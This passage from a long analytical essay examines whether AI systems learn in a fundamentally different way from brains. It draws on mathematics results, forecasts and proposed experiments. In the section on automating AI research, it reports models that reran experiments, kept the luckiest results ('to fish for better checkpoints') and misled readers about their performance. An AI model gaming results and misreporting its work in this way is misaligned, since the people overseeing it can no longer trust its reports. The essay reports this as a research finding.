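It is remarkable that cells in a dish improve at all, but the comparison has serious weaknesses as evidence about whether living tissue learns better than chips. The algorithms began with random weights and were not designed to learn from only 70 games. The researchers tried only a limited range of settings and left programs that plan with a learned model for future work. Those programs are the obvious comparison, since one of them, EfficientZero V2, learned many Atari games from two hours of play.

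The results are also less clear-cut than the headline. With some forms of input, the human cells started significantly worse than the algorithms, which makes their later improvement look larger. When the algorithms received images, only one of the three algorithms missed the opening ball significantly more often than the human cells in the last fifteen minutes.

Pong is also a very easy game. A program written to move the paddle with the ball needs no practice, so a small bias in how a culture responds to its electrodes could save it thousands of games of practice. A million living cells probably also have far more connections than the small networks they played against, which would give them an advantage whatever they were made of.

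The most telling result, which the researchers treat as secondary, is that a program based on active inference learned faster. Active inference is a theory in which a learner acts to keep its sensations close to what it expects. The program ran on an ordinary computer, so at least part of the cultures' advantage over the other three programs may come from how they learn, which software can copy.

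### Are organisms more than computers?

Some researchers reject the simulation argument. In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed what they call biological computationalism. They argue that brains do compute, but by mixing discrete events such as nerve impulses with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. In their view, processes at every scale affect one another, so nobody can separate the program from the cells that run it, and the need to save energy shapes the whole system.

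Most of this is plausible as a description, and it could mean that simulating a brain would take a great deal of computing power, because an engineer wouldn't know which details to leave out. But Milinkovic and Aru are mainly concerned with consciousness, and whether a simulated brain would feel anything is a separate question from whether it would learn to drive in 20 hours. A simulated chess player makes real moves, which can beat a real opponent. So when people who doubt machine consciousness say that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, they may be right about feelings, but the point doesn't apply to abilities.

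Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that living things constantly work out what is relevant, and that no algorithm is able to do this. An algorithm operates in what they call a small world, where someone has already defined the inputs, the possible actions and the goal. An animal lives in a large world, where almost anything could matter and most problems are not defined in advance. A program could follow a rule for picking out what matters, but it would need another rule to tell it when the first one applied, and so on without end. They argue that organisms escape this regress because they have to keep building and repairing themselves to stay alive, so food and danger matter to them before they have followed any rule.

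The problem they describe is real, and the artificial chicks that couldn't separate an object from its background failed because of it. But real chicks seem to solve it with a prior, which an engineer could also give a machine. Trained networks don't normally apply a rule about relevance either. Their weights make them respond more to some things than to others, as an animal's synapses do, so the regress doesn't have to start.

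A more basic difficulty is that Jaeger and colleagues name no task that a machine must fail. Recent models play ARC-AGI-3 at least as well as people, though it looks like a candidate for such a task because players have to discover the goal for themselves. Jaeger could fairly reply that a grid of coloured cells is a small world. But then any task with a fixed measure of success would also be a small world, and no test score could count against the theory.

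The theory might still apply to a machine left to itself for years, with nobody setting its problems. Even then, the theory requires an organisation that has to maintain itself, and chips don't obviously rule that out. A robot that had to find its own electricity and replace its own worn parts would also have something at stake.

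## What would a difference in learning mean for what AI can do?

If brains have a way of learning that today's training methods lack, there could be a limit to what AI can do with those methods. Or developers could eventually get every ability but need more data and computation for each one. Their models could also be uneven, performing very well where data are plentiful and poorly elsewhere. The difference could also last only until someone finds a better method.

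Several of these could be true together. For instance, high costs tend to make models' abilities uneven, because developers pay only for skills that many customers want. But only a ceiling would permanently prevent AI from gaining an ability.

### Mathematics and the ceiling

Byrnes argued in 2025 that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which lets them quickly reach the limits of existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go further. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, because a model can't normally copy the answers from its training data.

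Many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven for a long time. It dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in October that the problem was still beyond AI, and guessed that people and machines together might make further progress around 2050.

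On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day. In September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when an outside force pushes the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

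These successes were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. In the best single year of that period, four were resolved.

In October, OpenAI also published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By OpenAI's count, 63% of the results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried, and another 27% covered special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for research at this level.

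The claim that AI can't go beyond existing human knowledge is hard to reconcile with this record. The narrower claim that models can't form new concepts is harder to judge.

### New concepts or new uses of old ones

Some open problems need no new concepts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom wondered whether modern techniques could solve many of the obscure ones. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed to "solved", in some cases because someone rediscovered an old solution.

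OpenAI's October results include clear examples of known techniques applied to new problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The model used this trick in its solutions to two almost unrelated problems. Sauer still calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. If that is true, a machine limited to recombining known ideas could still do much of what human researchers do.

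The Riemann proof may also be a recombination. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, with help from Claude, sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. Alpöge's proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any other, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, also the highest share. Zador compares the approach to Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching far more moves than a person could.

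The map is rough because software assigned the steps to fields largely by file name. A proof of 17 million lines can also draw on more fields than a short one. But if Zador is right, the proof fits the second half of Tao's prediction, that someone would have to connect areas nobody had connected.

The October papers also contain what Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls "clever new ideas". One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes time proportional to *n* log *n* for a signal of *n* points, and the new one takes *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999. The improvement is useless in practice, but it shows that *n* log *n* isn't the limit.

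The Riemann proof may contain a new concept that nobody has noticed. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It is also unclear how much of the thinking was Claude's. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which suggests that he contributed more before then.

Most of the models' results aren't counterexamples, which might need little more than a large search. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21% of the October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

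Still, a person has already put every question on a list of open problems into words. David Bessis, a mathematician, recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard part of one of his own theorems was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the right definitions. The proof then followed fairly easily. A model that can prove any theorem it is given might be poor at this, and the results of 2026 are little evidence either way. Byrnes could therefore keep his view that models don't invent useful concepts, but he would have to accept that they can go far beyond human knowledge without doing so.

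### What an inefficient learner costs

An AI that needs far more data than a person to learn a skill may still do the work for less money, because its developer pays for the training once. If the training costs $50 million and customers use the skill 100 million times, training adds 50 cents to the cost of each use.

More generally, a skill that costs *F* to train and *r* to run each time costs *F*/*n* + *r* per use, where *n* is the number of uses. If a person charges *w* for the same job, the machine is cheaper once *n* exceeds *F*/(*w* − *r*). If the person charges $20 and the machine costs $1 to run, the $50 million skill breaks even after about 2.6 million uses. If training cost a hundredth as much, it would break even after about 26,000.

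| Number of uses | Training cost per use, $50 million skill | Training cost per use, $500,000 skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $0.50 | $0.005 |
| 1 million | $50 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 |
| 100 | $500,000 | $5,000 |

For common tasks, better sample efficiency would hardly change the price. It would matter a great deal for rare ones.

Patel makes the same point by imagining a person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would be close to retirement by the time they were useful and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading quickly and then work for everyone at once.

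Once a model has learned its skills, even research can be cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. These figures exclude the cost of training the model, which OpenAI can spread over its other customers.

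This reasoning fails when too few people need the skill. Epoch AI tested three models on Earthborne Rangers, a card game with 21 objectives. The models could play ten times and keep notes on what they had learned, but they remained far below an expert, who completed 20 objectives. The testers then gave them all the advice one experienced player could think of, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A developer could presumably train a model on millions of games, but few customers would pay for it. The newest models may not need that training, since Ou found that they improve with repeated play.

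Private knowledge poses a different problem, because the training data may not exist. Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. He says people who expect language models to learn this usually imagine a research project that collects emails and files from many successful owners, or builds a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human owner learned the job that way. The project could take years, and owners may never have written down what the developer most needs.

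Notes could give a model the restaurant's opening hours and suppliers, but probably not the owner's sense of which complaints matter.

### Cars and robots

Driving suits an inefficient learner better than any other physical skill, because millions of people want it, roads are fairly similar, and a company can copy the same trained software into every car. Waymo's simulator also generates artificial camera and laser readings, so the company can train its software on dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen.

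Development costs are harder to recover than in office work, though, because a physical car has to drive each mile. Suppose developing a driverless system costs $10 billion. Spread over the 300 million miles Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of October, that would add $33 a mile, more than passengers would pay. Over 30 billion miles, it would add 33 cents. A driverless-car company therefore has to lose money for years while its fleet grows, whereas a chatbot can serve 100 million customers within months of its release.

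General-purpose robots are much further behind, despite millions of hours of demonstrations. Patel blames this on inefficient learning, and says that if robots learned more efficiently, cheap humanoids would already be doing all kinds of useful jobs. Byrnes also points out that people adapt quickly to an unfamiliar robot. But a developer who has to collect new demonstrations for each robot must pay for training each time, and can spread that cost over fewer uses.

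Poor learning is probably not the only obstacle. A robot also needs durable hands, good touch sensors and a low price. But people can operate existing robots remotely to do useful work that software can't yet do with the same machines, so hardware can't be the whole explanation.

### An uneven profile

If models need a lot of data for each skill, how well they do a task should depend on how much data is available for it, not on how hard people find it. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Many mathematicians would also struggle at first, but most of them could learn within a few weeks if they had to.

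Results from ordinary work are consistent with this. Epoch AI's staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models scored 65% on average in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI ability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

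Differences in learning are only one explanation. These tasks require a worker to gather context and use several tools, and a new employee with no knowledge of the organisation would also do badly. Developers have also concentrated on tasks that software can grade automatically, as Hong and colleagues point out.

This affects how far AI's success in mathematics will spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes a lot of science and engineering, and it seems to include AI research, where a better training method produces a better score.

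### Can AI find a better way to learn?

If AI can do AI research, a gap in learning might not last long. Patel says the leading companies are counting on this and plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers make learning more efficient.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested a small version of this plan. The researchers chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

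Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human result. Sol's best method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After the researchers corrected for that and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to Sol. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

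The models also misled their readers about how well they had done. Both reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, which Fable 5's notes describe as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level, which can easily look like progress. A clear score was therefore not enough to make the task one that "you can definitely test", because someone still had to check how each model had obtained its score.

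Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the published technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Fable 5 also failed to match the paper's results when the researchers gave it the full text, so a lack of ideas was evidently only part of the difficulty.

The two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* support the same conclusion. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

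Finding a replacement for gradient descent, or a memory system as good as an animal's, would presumably be harder than matching one recent paper's improvement to existing training methods. The Decoder reports that Anthropic draws a similar distinction, saying Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

But both studies are small, and the models that hadn't seen the paper are no longer the best. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast. Given AI's results in mathematics in 2026, it would be rash to assume that their result holds for later models.

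### Different forecasts from the same gap

People who agree that AI learns inefficiently can still disagree widely about what that implies. Byrnes thinks the gap shows that a much better algorithm exists. He argues that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, so the brain must contain a fairly simple and very general way of learning. He guesses that a machine using it could reach human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, even starting from random weights.

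That guess is hard to reconcile with the usual estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations a second. A chip running at that speed would take twenty years to do as much computation as a brain does in its first twenty years. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps two weeks, which is about 500 times shorter. He must be assuming that the brain does much less computation than Carlsmith thinks, or that many chips will work in parallel.

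But his conclusions about safety don't depend on a single card. One of his readers estimated that renting a human lifetime's worth of computation costs about $200,000. If that were enough to train a machine as capable as a person, thousands of organisations could afford it, and governments that monitored giant data centres would miss most of them.

Byrnes also expects little warning. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it could far surpass people at nearly everything within two years, and possibly immediately. He therefore wants safety researchers to prepare for brain-like AI now, while it still looks irrelevant, and he studies the brain for that reason. He worries that campaigns against language models may help researchers seeking a more powerful alternative by letting those researchers present their work as the safer option.

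The LessWrong essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons takes nearly the opposite view from Byrnes on how much computation human-like learning would need. If the essay is right that most savings in data will require extra computation, such learning would probably appear first at companies with enormous data centres, where governments could more easily see it coming. The price of as much computation as a brain performs while growing up gives Byrnes some support, but only if someone finds an algorithm that uses that computation as well as a brain does.

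Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that something fundamental is missing. Bouchard lists six unsolved research problems, including learning from video, continual learning and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Bouchard concludes that general AI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that nobody can sensibly guess whether it is 30 years away or 120. Bouchard recommends following research on the six problems instead of watching benchmark scores.

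Some of that list is now out of date. Networks can learn much about depth and motion from a few months of a child's video, and the mathematics results are hard to dismiss as a failure to generalise. Bouchard's point about reliability has held up better, because when a model does two-thirds of an office job, someone still has to find and fix the rest.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies to this kind of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general AI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer or even deep learning itself, and asks how long that should take. His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. One way to write it is

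probability of waiting more than *s* years = *t*/(*t* + *s*).

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a one in four chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a one in four chance of an equally important advance within about five years. He points out that people who expect language models alone to reach general AI tend to give similar dates. A company that found the new method could quickly use it at full scale, because it would already have the chips.

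The same formula gives a one in four chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years, or that one like deep learning takes more than 48. Bouchard's longer dates are therefore quite possible. But safety planning has to take the early dates seriously even if the late ones are just as likely, and this is Alexander's main point. He advises forecasters to extrapolate from the current growth of language models, since a new method would probably take over if they stalled.

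Patel expects a lot of automation without any such breakthrough, because so much office work consists of common tasks that developers can train AI to do in advance. He thinks other jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, since AI makes their work more valuable.

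A reader of the LessWrong essay combines parts of these forecasts, predicting that larger language models will probably become generally capable even if nobody fixes their inefficient learning. But they would be slow to acquire deep new skills, so they wouldn't quickly improve themselves beyond human control. A better learning method could end that slow period suddenly, because the industry can adopt a new technique within about a year, as it did with reinforcement learning on checkable problems in 2025.

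## Which tests would tell the two views apart?

Writers with widely different forecasts mostly cite the same facts, which they can do because the best-known facts fit both views. Machines should need more data than people if brains learn in a way that gradient descent can't match, but also if children simply start with better priors and larger networks. Benchmark scores would rise in either case, since even a learner with a permanent limit can improve for years before reaching it. Brain-like representations are also weak evidence for either view, because quite different learning rules can produce them.

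A result is useful only if the two sides gave it different probabilities:

odds after = odds before × *P*(result if the gap is qualitative)/*P*(result if it is quantitative).

A result helps decide between the two views only if the two sides gave it different probabilities. If both sides gave higher scores next year a 90% chance, seeing higher scores wouldn't favor either view. If one side gave a result an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%, seeing that result would multiply the odds in favor of the first side's view by four. Both sides also have to state their probabilities before the experiment, because a clever advocate can make almost any result fit afterwards.

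### Withholding a piece of knowledge

An experimenter can test whether a model can acquire a new idea by keeping that idea out of its training data. The model learns only from texts written before a certain date, or from modern texts with one field removed. The experimenter then either teaches the model the missing material, as in Byrnes's linear algebra example, or gives it the evidence that led people to the idea and checks whether it finds the idea too.

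Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious version. He would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) predicts that a language model would fail. Zahavy accepts that such models are good at induction (inferring a rule from many cases) and are quickly mastering deduction (applying a rule to a case), but he calls them "structurally incapable" of abduction, the leap to a new explanation. He chose relativity because Einstein had too few observations to infer it by induction. As a remedy, he proposes a world model that obeys physics and draws on several senses, which developers could train by gradient descent. A failure would therefore support his case against learning from text but would be only weak evidence against gradient descent. People who think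 the gap is one of degree should expect models trained on old text to make easy discoveries first and harder ones as the models grow.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, especially when the link between that knowledge and the question is indirect.

Disguising the question doesn't solve the problem either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was compared with Lorentz's aether theory. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the researchers used the real names, and in 48% when they renamed everything. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer.

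The results for individual episodes are less clear. The model got relativity right every time, even when the episode was disguised, so it may have recognised the episode anyway. It couldn't have read about two invented episodes, yet its score on them still fell from 83% to 25% when they were disguised. The names must have been giving it some other kind of hint.

### Models that stop in 1930

Several teams have avoided these problems by training models from scratch on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained the largest described so far, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) built another, TypewriterLM, and compared the old-text models on easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

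| Model | Dates of training text | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

These are weak models. TypewriterLM does worse than GPT-2 XL despite having more than four times as many parameters, although some of the questions may assume things nobody knew in 1913.

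Levine and his co-authors tested whether models trained on text from before the digital computer could learn to program. They put a few Python functions in each model's context and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web data, which included code, but their results improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, an old-text model called Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

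Talkie learned more when training changed its weights. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm trained it on 100,000 records of software agents working on programming tasks. It then solved 4.48% of 446 software problems, averaged over five runs. A companion model that had started from web text solved 5.75% after the same training, averaged over three runs. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, and both scores are so low that a real advantage from web text might not show up. Still, a model that knew almost nothing about computers learned to fix some modern software by gradient descent, whereas it had learned little beyond one-line programs from examples in its context. This fits Byrnes's distinction between weights and context, though Talkie also had far more to learn from in 100,000 records than in a handful of functions.

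Attempts at discovery have gone worse. According to China's *Science and Technology Daily*, which summarised a report in *Nature* in September 2026, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. One of the model's answers suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but most only imitated the language of old physics books.

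Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, suggests an easier target. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon's master's thesis showed that electric circuits can carry out the logic of George Boole. This required connecting two known subjects, but no new physics. Sloan asked Talkie whether there might be any correspondence between circuits and Boole's logic. The question nearly gives the answer away, but Talkie replied "I think not." Sloan doesn't consider the test fair, because nobody had trained Talkie to reason at length before answering.

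One of these models could fail for several reasons other than a limit on learning. The software used to scan old books makes many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on such text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same books, or about 70% after simple cleaning of the text. There is also less old text to train on. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion.

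Successes are hard to interpret for a different reason, because later knowledge leaks into the training text through misdated documents and modern introductions. Talkie, for example, learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues check for leaks by measuring how badly a model predicts short descriptions of events from each year. If nothing leaked, the error should be higher for events after the model's cutoff date. It generally is for the old-text models, while a modern model's error stays fairly flat. This makes a wholesale leak unlikely, but it can't rule out a single later physics lecture in the training text, which would be enough to spoil the relativity test.

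The relativity test also lacks a sensible human comparison. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, so a machine's failure to find it wouldn't show that the machine differs from people. Learning linear algebra from a textbook is a better test because thousands of students manage it every year. An experimenter could remove linear algebra from a modern corpus and keep most of its trillions of tokens. Filtering would be difficult because the subject is used throughout physics, statistics and computing. A loose filter would leave traces of it, and a strict one would remove much of the surrounding mathematics.

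Simulated data avoid the filtering. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. This failure is clearer than Talkie's because the data contained the evidence for a single law. But Newton had strong reasons to look for one simple law that applied everywhere, and nothing inclines a model of orbits toward one, so the model could have lacked a prior.

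### The shape of the curve

Another test would limit the training data to what a person gets by adulthood, perhaps 200 million words and some years of video, while developers keep enlarging the network and improving the training method. If the gap is one of degree, the error should fall to the human level. If it is one of kind, the error should level off above that, whichever gradient-based method the developers try.

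The developers would need to measure error on tasks that people also attempt. Next-token loss is unsuitable because language models surpassed people on it years ago. The developers would also need to train on smaller portions of the same experience to see whether the curve is levelling off. Without a floor, each hundredfold increase in data should cut the error to the same fraction of its previous value. In the earlier invented example of a curve that levels off, the error fell to 38% of its previous value, then to 54%, then to 85%. A fraction that rises towards 1 indicates a floor, and detecting that rise takes at least three measurements because two give only one fraction.

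Even if a system's performance clearly levels off, the limit may come only from its training recipe. Kim and colleagues' networks seemed to level off until the team combined several of them. If a gradient-trained system reached the human level from the experience a human gets, it would refute the data claim for the skills tested. A system that levelled off wouldn't confirm the claim, because a better recipe might always improve it. The strongest evidence sceptics could hope for is a long series of good recipes that all level off at about the same place.

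Designers can also add data unintentionally, for instance by training a small model on a large one's answers. A fair rule might allow them any starting point that would fit into a human genome and was not derived from human text.

The studies that trained models on a child's experience are a start, but they don't yet provide a curve of test scores against model size. That would require giving the same broad set of tests to people and to a series of models of increasing size.

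### Changing only the learning rule

Neither of these experiments isolates the learning rule. To do that, researchers would keep the network design, the data and the objective fixed and change only the procedure that updates the connections. Someone who thinks the brain has a better rule should expect an alternative to backpropagation to reach the same skill from far fewer examples, while someone who thinks the rule hardly matters should expect backpropagation to do about as well as any alternative.

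A saving can take two forms, and researchers need several sizes of dataset to tell them apart. If each rule's error follows (*A*/*D*)^α, reaching an error of *e* takes *A*/*e*^(1/α) examples. For two rules, 1 and 2, the ratio of examples needed is

*D*₁/*D*₂ = (*A*₁/*A*₂) × *e*^(1/α₂ − 1/α₁).

When the exponents are equal, *e* drops out of the ratio, and the better rule reduces the data needed by the same factor at every level of skill. When they differ, the advantage grows as the target error gets smaller. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, every tenfold cut in the target error makes the ratio about seven times larger, so a learner using the worse rule would need far more data to catch up.

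The results so far, such as Leutenegger's, come from small networks and mostly favour backpropagation. Synthetic gradients have sometimes beaten it, but they still estimate a slope. None of the tests was large enough for its results to matter much to a language model developer, and a rule that does badly in a small network might do better in a huge one.

The comparison is also hard to make fair, because engineers chose today's network designs partly for how well backpropagation trains them. A new rule might need a different design, but then researchers couldn't tell whether the rule or the design caused a difference in results. At the least, they should spend as much effort tuning the new rule as they spend tuning backpropagation. Better results from a new rule would be strong evidence, but worse results would eliminate only that rule. Since nobody knows which rule the brain uses, there is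 no obvious point at which to stop testing new ones.

### The price of a new skill

Patel's best argument was that even a fully trained model needs more data than an educated adult to learn its next skill. To test this, experimenters would choose something unfamiliar to both, such as an invented language or a company's private database, fix a level of performance, and compute

*R* = examples the model needs / examples the person needs.

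They would then repeat the measurement with each new generation of models. Patel should expect *R* to stay well above 1 for lasting skills, however large the models become. People who think scale and better recipes will be enough should expect *R* to fall towards 1.

Existing results give very different values of *R*. It was below 1 for GPT-6 Astra on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, where a skill only has to last for one game. It was 3.5 for the weight changes in Han and McClelland's chess experiment. A repeat of that experiment on current models would be cheap and should include the reversed statements.

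Benchmarks of learning during use are only beginning to appear. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presented Continual Learning Bench, which has sequences of related tasks in six fields, including poker, epidemiology and sales forecasting. In the database sequence, a system answers a series of questions about unfamiliar data, and it should need fewer queries as it learns how the tables fit together. Then the tables change, and the system has to work out which of what it learned still applies.

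A strong model can score well on such tasks without learning anything, so Asawa runs every system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped between tasks:

gain = reward with memory − reward without memory.

A system that scores 0.72 with memory and 0.70 without it has a higher reward than one that scores 0.60 with memory and 0.40 without it, but the second system gained ten times as much from its experience (0.20 versus 0.02).

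Leaving all the earlier experience in the context worked better than more elaborate and expensive systems for managing memory. This surprised Asawa, though he concedes that longer sequences might change the ranking. The models also made some mistakes that few people would make. One forecast sales too high, then too low, and then went back to its first forecast instead of trying something in between. Another read its own notes on an earlier study and wrongly decided that they didn't apply.

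The results Asawa presented compare AI systems only with one another, so they don't yield a value for *R*. Human data workers could take the same sequences to provide the missing comparison. Experimenters should also retest everyone a week later, without the original material, and report a model's scores with and without its notes separately. Otherwise one side will cite the score with notes, which includes learning in context, and the other will cite the score without notes, which reflects learning in the weights.

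Preparation is the hardest thing to control, as it was with ARC-AGI-3. If developers train on imitations of a benchmark, *R* will fall even if the models learn no faster than before, so test makers would have to invent new kinds of skill for each generation of models.

### When the definitions move

All four tests, however well designed, can fail to tell the two views apart because either side can change what its claim means.

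Defenders of current methods can call every new component an ordinary improvement. If language models alone aren't enough, developers can add reinforcement learning, then a world model, then a memory that updates its own weights, and each step looks modest. The final system might have everything the critics said was missing, and its builders could still describe it as deep learning plus engineering. Asawa suspects that much current research suffers from a sunk cost fallacy because it adds continual learning to models that weren't designed for it. He suggests that a system designed for it from the beginning might look nothing like today's. It isn't obvious which view such a system would support.

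Critics can retreat in the other direction, by reserving the word "real" for whatever models can't yet do. Once a model solves open problems, they can say that real discovery means inventing concepts, and they can later change that standard too. Mullainathan thinks that when an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, it introduced small new abstractions and made a genuine conceptual advance, but he adds that, unlike Einstein, it still combined ideas from the existing literature. If a model trained on texts up to 1911 did produce general relativity, a critic could point out that those texts already contained the necessary geometry. Or the critic could say that the model lacked Einstein's conviction that the universe is a unified whole. The Ruffian, a newsletter by Ian Leslie, credits that kind of belief with guiding great scientists, but a test score can't show whether a model has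 it.

Byrnes's linear algebra example is testable. It names a subject, a method of teaching and an outcome, so a model's performance could prove him wrong.

A fixed boundary would help tell the two views apart, and a simple one is whether a new system still trains its weights by gradients of an error. Larger networks, world models, replay and Hope's layered memory all fall inside it. So does Doc-to-LoRA, since gradient descent trained the network that writes the updates. A system that learned by a rule unrelated to gradients would fall outside, and if it needed a thousandth of the data, the critics of gradient descent would have been right.

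The line between gradient training and other kinds of learning has to depend on how the system calculates its updates, because every learning rule that works reduces error on average. Some cases are hard to classify, such as equilibrium propagation, which only approximates the gradient. It seems reasonable to count it as gradient training, provided that both sides agree to this before anyone knows how well it works.

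This boundary settles only the dispute about gradient descent. Someone who thinks that machines lack the right memory or innate structure would be counted as wrong if any gradient-trained system succeeded, even one with exactly the memory they had said was missing. The two sides could draw a second boundary by listing the components in use on a given date and counting anything else as new. If a system with gradient-trained weights and an unlisted form of memory then learned like a person, it would refute both the claim that gradient descent can't produce such learning and the claim that today's systems only need to be bigger.
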